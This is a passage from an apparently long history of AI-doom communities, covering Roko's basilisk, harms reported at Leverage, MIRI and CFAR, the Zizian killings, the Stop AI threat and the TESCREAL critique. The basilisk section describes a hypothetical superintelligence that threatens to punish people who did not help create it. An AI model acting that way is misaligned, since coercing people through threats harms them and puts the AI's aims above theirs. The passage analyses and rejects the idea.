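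Krueger has chosen not to have children and has turned down highly paid work at AI companies. Mowshowitz, who thinks disaster more likely than Krueger does, keeps saving, partly for his family's peace of mind. Shapira and his two guests discussed whether to have children when the chance of doom is high. People who decide against it usually think of the child's death, or of the work they could do with the time. The case for having children is that a child who lives for ten happy years has still had them, and that parents have never known what was coming. An estimate of the risk cannot settle the question, because people who give the same estimate may disagree about whether a short life is worth having.

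The mood has changed a lot since Kurzweil took 250 pills a day to live until the singularity, and attitudes to health have changed with it. Respekt's *Ok, doomer! Návštěva ve světě pesimistických kazatelů ze Sillicon Valley* describes a 90-minute session on survival strategies in San Francisco, which Vishal Maini, a technology investor of about 30, led for about a dozen people. The invitation asked them to accept as at least plausible that within five years AI would do most office work or that people would no longer be the most intelligent beings on the planet. Maini joked that he could finally start smoking, since he expected AI either to cure all diseases or to kill everyone within ten to 20 years.

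Lifelong smoking shortens life by about ten years on average. If there is a 20% chance that AI does neither of the things Maini mentioned, taking up smoking would shorten his life by an expected two years, and the non-alcoholic wine suggests that he knows this. Kurzweil and Maini both expect a cure for everything, but Kurzweil was 56 when he published his regimen, so he had to worry about dying before the cure came in a way that a man of 30 does not.

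The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2025 that some leading AI researchers were working 80 to 100 hours a week. If the next two years decide everything, as Coxon's colleagues told him, an hour of work now is worth more than an hour later, and researchers can rest afterwards. But long hours are the hardest change to interpret, as well as the easiest to find, because people in other fast-growing industries also work them when there is a fortune to be made, without any such belief. Such hours are also hard to sustain if the deadline moves. Yudkowsky expected to finish his AI, or to see a nanotechnological war, within a few years of 2000, and anyone who had worked 100 hours a week on that assumption would have been exhausted long before ChatGPT.

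## 2010 to 2026: Harm to members and criticism of the ideology

Believing that the next few years will decide everything can lead people to work long hours, but it can also do more serious harm. Some people who took the idea of superintelligence to heart had nightmares or breakdowns, and a few joined a group that prosecutors connect with several killings. Critics argue that the ideology also harms people who have never heard of it. The first episode to attract wide attention began with a LessWrong post in July 2010.

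### Roko's basilisk

A user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who knew it was possible but didn't do enough to create it. The argument became known as a "basilisk", after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because just hearing it would supposedly put someone in danger. LessWrong's *Roko’s basilisk* explains the decision theory behind it.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players chooses to cooperate or defect. They get $10 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, he gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, so under causal decision theory, the most popular theory among specialists, both defect and get $1. But a player who faces an exact copy of himself knows that the copy will choose as he does. They will get either $10 each or $1 each, so he does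 better to cooperate. Yudkowsky had proposed "timeless decision theory" to give this answer. An agent that follows it takes account of other agents whose decisions mirror its own, even if neither can affect the other.

Roko applied this to agents who live at different times. Suppose Alice lives now, and Bob is an AI that will exist later. If Alice knows exactly how Bob's program works, and the program will harm her unless she has left Bob a large sum of money, she has a reason to leave it, although Bob does not exist yet. Roko's argument then went roughly as follows:

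1. A superintelligence that wanted the best for humanity would want to exist as soon as possible.
2. If people expected it to punish those who held back, some of them would do more to create it.
3. It might therefore have committed itself to punishing anyone who knew about existential risks but "didn't give 100% of their disposable incomes" to reducing them.
4. It would concentrate on people who had thought about this argument, because they were the most likely to predict the punishment and respond to it.

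Roko meant this as a reason not to build such an AI. Many later accounts reversed his point and presented the basilisk as a way to frighten people into donating.

Other LessWrong users generally rejected the argument at the time. Once the AI exists, it cannot change what people did before, so punishing them would use up resources and achieve nothing. A follower of timeless decision theory might reply that the threat works only if the AI will carry it out. But people would have to know the AI's program well enough to tell a real threat from an empty one, and they cannot know it before anyone has designed the AI. Yudkowsky pointed out that the AI would do best if people believed the threat and it then did not carry it out.

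Alice can also decide never to give in to blackmail, in which case Bob gains nothing by threatening her. And anyone can invent an opposite basilisk that punishes people for having hurried, with as much evidence for it as for the original.

Yudkowsky made Roko's argument famous by trying to suppress it. He called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject for several years. He later wrote that he had never thought Roko was right, but was shocked that Roko, believing he had found an idea that would get people tortured, had immediately published it. Because of the ban, members couldn't publicly explain why they disagreed with the argument, and outsiders concluded that they believed it.

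Roko wrote that the idea had given someone at the Singularity Institute terrible nightmares. This is a second-hand report about one anonymous person, but it shows where a duty to hasten AI can lead. Even before Roko added the threat of punishment, many readers thought that each day of delay meant 150,000 deaths, or vastly more by Bostrom's figures. If so, no donation is ever large enough, and even the money spent on a restaurant meal would have saved lives if donated.

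Someone who spots the flaw in the decision theory can stop fearing the punishment, but still has to answer the demand to give everything. One answer is that people who give everything burn out, which Yudkowsky had recognised when he told bankers to give as much as their "mind and will" permitted. Another is that reaching the singularity sooner may not be what saves lives.

### The accounts of 2021

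In autumn 2021 several people described their experiences at Leverage Research, a group in Oakland led by Geoff Anders that hoped to save the world through a better understanding of psychology. Leverage shared friends and recruits with the rationalist community and helped run a fellowship for effective altruists, but it was not primarily an AI project, and there is no sign that its members called themselves Singularitarians.

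An anonymous friend of several members listed the group's practices in *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*. Perhaps half the members lived in the apartment complex where they worked. Members had to sign an agreement that stopped them from publishing almost anything, and one was sternly reprimanded for starting a personal blog on an unrelated subject. Each paid member had a "trainer", who judged their work and also gave them something like therapy. Members believed they had the only plan that could save the world, and it included taking over the government of the United States or the world.

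Zoe Curzi, a former member, described lasting symptoms of trauma. She wrote that a supervisor had told her Anders was probably the best philosopher who had ever lived. Some members came to fear that others had implanted harmful, even demonic, processes in their minds.

Larissa Rowe, who handled personnel matters for Leverage, replied that the therapy-like sessions had always been optional. She confirmed that Leverage's executive director had had three long-term relationships with women who worked for Leverage or its affiliates, and said the relationships were consensual. Some former members felt severely harmed, while others considered the group a deeply worthwhile experiment. One remembered kind colleagues and the best intellectual environment of their life, and said the worst part had been hostility from rationalists and effective altruists, including hate mail. Both kinds of report may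 be accurate, because the group was large and decentralised, and a member's experience probably depended a lot on their trainer.

The original organisation had broken up in 2019, and Rowe said that Leverage had been developing professional standards since then. After Curzi's account, Leverage held an inquiry into what staff had experienced and published its findings, including mistakes it had made. A board member of an affiliated company led the inquiry, so it was not independent. According to LessWrong's *Leverage Research*, outsiders offered a $100,000 bounty for information. At first the offer covered only negative information, which would have been a poor guide to what was typical, but they later extended it to positive information.

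Curzi's account encouraged Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, to publish her own. Taylor (2021) argued in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that most of what people condemned at Leverage had also happened around those two organisations. In 2017 their leaders came to expect human-level AI soon, and MIRI became very secretive. Managers told researchers not even to ask each other what they were working on. People discouraged Taylor from writing a blog post about when AI would arrive, saying that serious discussion of the question might make it arrive sooner.

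In October 2017 she had a psychotic break after taking psychedelic drugs to try to fix several deep mental problems at once. She believed that she was evil and had destroyed parts of the world with demonic powers. She spent a week or two in a psychiatric hospital and was then severely depressed for months. She later asked whether this was so surprising in someone who had spent a year seriously considering whether a blog post could destroy the world. She knew of at least three other people close to MIRI and CFAR who had gone into psychiatric institutions.

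Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, thought Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered. Others disputed her explanation. A psychiatrist who knew the community thought most of the cases involved a smaller circle around a former president of the institute. He said its members encouraged each other to distrust institutions, take drugs, and avoid treatment when they became ill, but admitted he had no hard evidence for all of this. A member of that circle, whose own breakdown was probably among those the psychiatrist meant, replied that the former president had not caused it. He suggested that the former president sought out people with unusual minds, some of whom would have become ill anyway.

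A former employee of both MIRI and CFAR was confident that the harm at Leverage had been more widespread and of a different kind. Taylor did not regret choosing MIRI over a job at Google, and did not think Google or a university would have been better for her.

CFAR held an event at which current and former staff tried to name what they had kept hidden. Its former head of workshops declined to attend because he did not believe he would be welcome or safe there. One insider, evidently Anna Salamon, concluded that spending weeks or months in a workshop atmosphere could harm people, even though a four-day workshop often helped them.

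### Stakes, secrecy and a single circle

Suppose Ruth, the software engineer who was choosing between a trading firm and safety research, joins a small research group. She believes the group may decide whether humanity survives, so she feels guilty about every weekend off. She starts to wonder whether the director's plan is dangerous. She can't ask an old friend for advice, because describing the plan would break her promise of secrecy. Her housemates also work for the group, and one is her mentor. If she objects and loses the argument, she may lose her job, her home and most of her friends in the same month.

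Each of these arrangements has a good reason behind it. The stakes may be high, some research is dangerous to publish, and shared houses are cheap and friendly. But together they make it hard for Ruth to find out whether her fears are reasonable. Taylor came to think that solving the alignment problem was uniquely her job, while growing distant from old friends and family, who might have told her it wasn't.

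The same overlap makes other kinds of mistreatment harder to report. In 2023 several women told Bloomberg Businessweek about sexual harassment and abuse in the Bay Area's rationalist community. A woman there who wants to complain about a man may depend on him or his friends for work or a place to live.

Groups can reduce these risks without giving up their cause. An employee's manager should not also be her therapist, and employees should be able to complain to someone outside the organisation. Even if research has to be secret, groups can let staff discuss their working conditions with anyone.

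None of the accounts can show how common such harm is. Suppose that all four of the people Taylor counted, including herself, had become psychotic within three years. In the general population, about 30 people in 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder each year. In a circle of 200 people, the expected number over three years is

200 × 3 × 30 ÷ 100,000 = 0.18,

so four cases would be more than 20 times the usual rate. In a circle of 5,000 people, the expected number is 4.5, and four cases would be unremarkable. Taylor was writing about people close to the two organisations, which suggests a number nearer to 200. But she may also have missed cases, and the work may have attracted people who were already at higher risk.

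### The Zizians

The Zizians are a splinter group that outsiders named after Ziz LaSota, a blogger who came to the Bay Area to work on the danger from AI and attended CFAR's programmes. LaSota and her associates were vegans and anarchists. They came to think that CFAR and MIRI were corrupt, and accused the two organisations of discriminating against transgender people, misusing donations to pay off an accuser and ignoring the interests of animals in their plans for AI. Members did not call themselves Singularitarians, but the group's origin in the community is well documented.

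In 2019 masked members of the group protested at a CFAR event and handed out leaflets. The camp's staff called the police, who sent a SWAT team and arrested the protesters. Taylor first heard that someone had reported a gun, but the protesters did not have one. She also connects the group with the suicides of two long-time LessWrong writers who had been tormented by guilt, though suicide rarely has a single cause.

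LaSota's writings drew on timeless decision theory to argue that a person should never give in to a threat. This can be a good policy for an agent whose enemies can predict its behaviour, because they will then not bother to threaten it. An ordinary opponent can't make that prediction and will threaten anyway, so the person who refuses to yield ends up in a fight. The basilisk also mistakenly assumes that people and their opponents know each other's minds. No one has proven that the idea influenced any of the violence.

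In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, a critical essay about the rationalists, Duncan (2026) links the group's members to six deaths, while other accounts report four murders. The figures are compatible because two of the six dead were associates of the group who died in confrontations with other people.

| Date and place | Deaths | Legal position at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022, Vallejo, California | Emma Borhanian, an associate of the group. Her landlord, Curtis Lind, shot her during what prosecutors call an attack on him by his tenants | Prosecutors had charged two other tenants with attempting to murder Lind and with murder over Borhanian's death |
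| December 2022, Pennsylvania | Richard and Rita Zajko, the parents of an associate | Prosecutors had charged nobody with the killings |
| January 2025, Vallejo | Lind, who was due to testify against his former tenants | Prosecutors had charged Maximilian Snyder with murder |
| January 2025, Vermont | David Maland, a Border Patrol agent, and Ophelia Bauckholt, an associate, in a shoot-out during a traffic stop | Federal prosecutors had charged Teresa Youngblut with Maland's murder and were seeking the death penalty. Youngblut had pleaded not guilty |

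Police in Maryland arrested LaSota in February 2025. She faced trespassing, weapons and drug charges, but by the end of the year nobody had charged her with a killing, and no court had convicted anyone over any of these deaths.

A trial can establish who killed someone and sometimes why, but not how dangerous a community of thousands is. The group was tiny and had broken with the organisations it came from. But its members met in the rationalist community, and learned there to think that their own choices might decide the fate of the world.

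### The Stop AI case

Members of Stop AI, a Bay Area campaign group with no known connection to the Zizians, committed themselves to nonviolence and blocked the entrances of OpenAI's offices to demand a permanent ban on superintelligence. On 21 November 2025, OpenAI told its San Francisco employees to stay inside after a report that a man formerly associated with the group had threatened to harm them.

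Stop AI said that this man, one of its founders, had assaulted another member who refused to give him access to the group's money, and had made statements renouncing nonviolence. The group said it had expelled him and warned the police. These are the group's statements, not court findings. No attack on OpenAI took place.

Someone who believes that a company is about to kill everyone may conclude that violence against its staff is justified. Even if the belief were true, attacking one company would not stop the others trying to build superintelligence, and it would discredit the people asking governments to stop them all. Stop AI's members told outsiders about a danger in their own group, although doing so was certain to embarrass them. The accounts from Leverage suggest that this is hard to do in a closed group.

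### TESCREAL

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres object to the beliefs themselves. In 2024 they published "The TESCREAL Bundle" in First Monday. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The modern form of cosmism that Ben Goertzel promotes is the hope that people will merge with machines and spread through the universe. Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future is a moral priority.

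Gebru and Torres argue that these ideologies overlap, descend from the eugenics movement of the early twentieth century, and drive the race to build AGI. They think the race harms people now, especially those with the least power.

The historical argument is strongest for transhumanism. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word in 1957, soon afterwards became president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Some later transhumanists also ranked people by intelligence. In a 1996 message to the Extropians' mailing list, Nick Bostrom used a racist slur and claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people. He apologised for the message in 2023.

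But two movements can share an origin and still differ. Eugenicists also founded much of modern statistics, yet a statistician who tests vaccines is not practising eugenics. Governments that adopted eugenics sterilised people by force, whereas the Extropians wanted individuals to be free to alter themselves. I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion is about designing machines and does not obviously draw on Huxley. Gebru and Torres can reply that voluntary selection still treats some kinds of people as better than others. This criticism applies more directly to Yudkowsky and Soares, who hope that genetic methods can produce people clever enough to make AI safe, than to a researcher who tests chatbots.

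Writers also disagree about whether the seven ideologies form a single bundle. James Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh criticised the idea in 2023 as a kind of conspiracy theory that ignored the left-wing tradition in futurism. Ozy Brennan objected in the magazine Asterisk in 2024 that it lumps together people who disagree. The ideologies do have real connections, since the Singularitarians came out of the Extropians' list and the same few donors funded several of the later groups. But Soares wants to ban the development of superintelligence and effective accelerationists want to speed it up, so an acronym that covers both is little help in predicting what either will do.

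The moral argument is that people who care about trillions of future lives will neglect those who are suffering now. When asked about present dangers such as biometric surveillance, Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, replied that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter" (quoted in Silva 2026, *Whose Safety?*). Taken to its limit, this attitude leads to what Karnofsky called Pascal's Mugging, in which a tiny chance of securing a vast number of future lives outweighs any suffering today.

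This is a serious objection to anyone who reasons that way, but many people who worry about AI do not. The Singularity Institute's staff rejected such arguments in 2011. Someone who thinks that AI may kill everyone within ten years doesn't need to count future people, because the eight billion alive now are reason enough to worry. That doesn't settle how much attention other harms should get, since a person can work to prevent a disaster and still be wrong to ignore people who are already being harmed.

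Gebru and Torres fear that talk of extinction and utopia lets companies avoid responsibility for harm they are already doing. Silva tried to measure part of this by studying 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. The share of papers about AI safety rose from 0.5% to 6.4%, overtaking AI ethics. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned direct harm to society, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race, and none made it a central topic.

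The last finding is weaker than it looks. A language model assigned each paper to a single category based on its title and abstract. Its instructions defined ethics as research on harms such as discrimination, and safety as research on dangers such as misuse and loss of control. A paper mainly about racial discrimination would therefore count as ethics however its authors described it. The growth in safety research also does not prove that it displaced ethics research, because the conferences published almost three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020.

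Silva's evidence about company policies is more direct. In most of their published frameworks, AI developers specify when to act on dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, but not when to act on discrimination. The two exceptions are the frameworks from the chip maker NVIDIA and the AI company Cohere. Companies that define safety for themselves can leave out the harms that would be most expensive to fix.

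Gebru and Torres also argue on engineering grounds that a system meant to do anything can't be tested the way a bridge can. Engineers know what loads a bridge has to carry, but nobody can list everything such a system will have to do. They recommend building systems for defined purposes instead. Their opponents at MIRI recommend something very similar, since Soares would allow narrow systems for cancer research and forbid general ones. The two sides disagree about which danger matters, but they have reason to support some of the same laws.

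### Becker's criticism and later developments

Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, criticised the same family of ideas in *More Everything Forever* (2025). In a favourable review, *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, Farrell (2025) describes Becker's main target as an "ideology of technological salvation". People who hold it expect a well-designed AI to solve every other problem, and look forward to unlimited energy and immortal life in space. Becker thinks they are avoiding difficult political choices, and that accepting physical limits makes those choices clearer.

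Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. If energy use grew by 3% a year, it would exceed all that sunlight in about 300 years. This is a good reason to doubt that growth on Earth can continue indefinitely, and Kurzweil's prediction that the universe will "wake up" would face much harder limits. But the calculation doesn't show that superintelligence is impossible, since a machine could be far more intelligent than people and use no more power than a city.

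Farrell, a political scientist, is more worried about how these ideas influence governments. Citing private conversations, he reports that prominent officials in the Biden administration expected something like Vinge's singularity soon, and that this was the main reason they denied China the most advanced chips. Readers can't check these conversations, but if he is right, a theory from a small mailing list helped shape relations between the United States and China. His claim that rationalists and longtermists founded OpenAI is less convincing, since most of its founders did not describe themselves as either.

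Farrell also allows that the fantasies may have been useful. The sociologist Max Weber thought that Calvinists' fear of damnation made them work and save, and so helped to create modern capitalism. Farrell suggests that hopes of immortality may similarly have persuaded people to fund AI models that would otherwise have seemed too speculative.

Torres once shared these hopes. In *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, Torres (2026) recalls reading Kurzweil around 2006 and being horrified that he gave humanity only a little better than an even chance of surviving its new technologies. Kurzweil's argument that these technologies were inevitable then persuaded Torres to embrace the singularity. About ten years later, Torres worked as a research assistant on Kurzweil's sequel. They now reject the idea that superintelligence is inevitable. In November 2026, after the American midterm elections,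 Torres was founding an institute to oppose TESCREAL and hoped to influence newly elected progressives in Congress.

### Purpose, friendship and wellbeing

Many members say these communities improved their lives. Taylor met many of her friends through LessWrong and MIRI, and for a time she found the experience great fun. She also did some of her best research there, including work on how to assign sensible probabilities to unproven mathematical statements.

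Duncan describes the Secular Solstice held in Berkeley in December 2025, where nearly 500 people met in a music hall with a band and a choir of 28. Raymond Arnold had started the tradition in 2011 with 19 friends in a New York apartment. The lights went out one by one as the songs moved from the distant past towards the future. At the darkest point Arnold told the audience, his voice breaking, "I don't think we're gonna make it." Afterwards people could sit together around a fire. Someone who already fears that AI will kill everyone is probably better off among friends who understand the fear than alone. But an evening like this may also make that outcome seem more certain than the evidence warrants, because everyone in the room appears to share the fear.

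Personal testimony is a poor way to tell whether the benefits outweigh the harm. Happy members tend to stay and recommend the community to others. Some unhappy members leave quietly, and others have a strong reason to write about what happened to them.

Surveys are a little better as evidence. CFAR surveyed participants before its workshops in 2014 and 2015 and again about a year later, and reported small average improvements in wellbeing. This counts against the idea that its short workshops usually did harm, but the study had no comparison group, and some participants may have felt better a year later even without a workshop. Most had also paid thousands of dollars to improve themselves, which gave them a reason to believe they had improved. The study covered people who attended for a few days, whereas Taylor and Curzi had organised their working and social lives around the cause.
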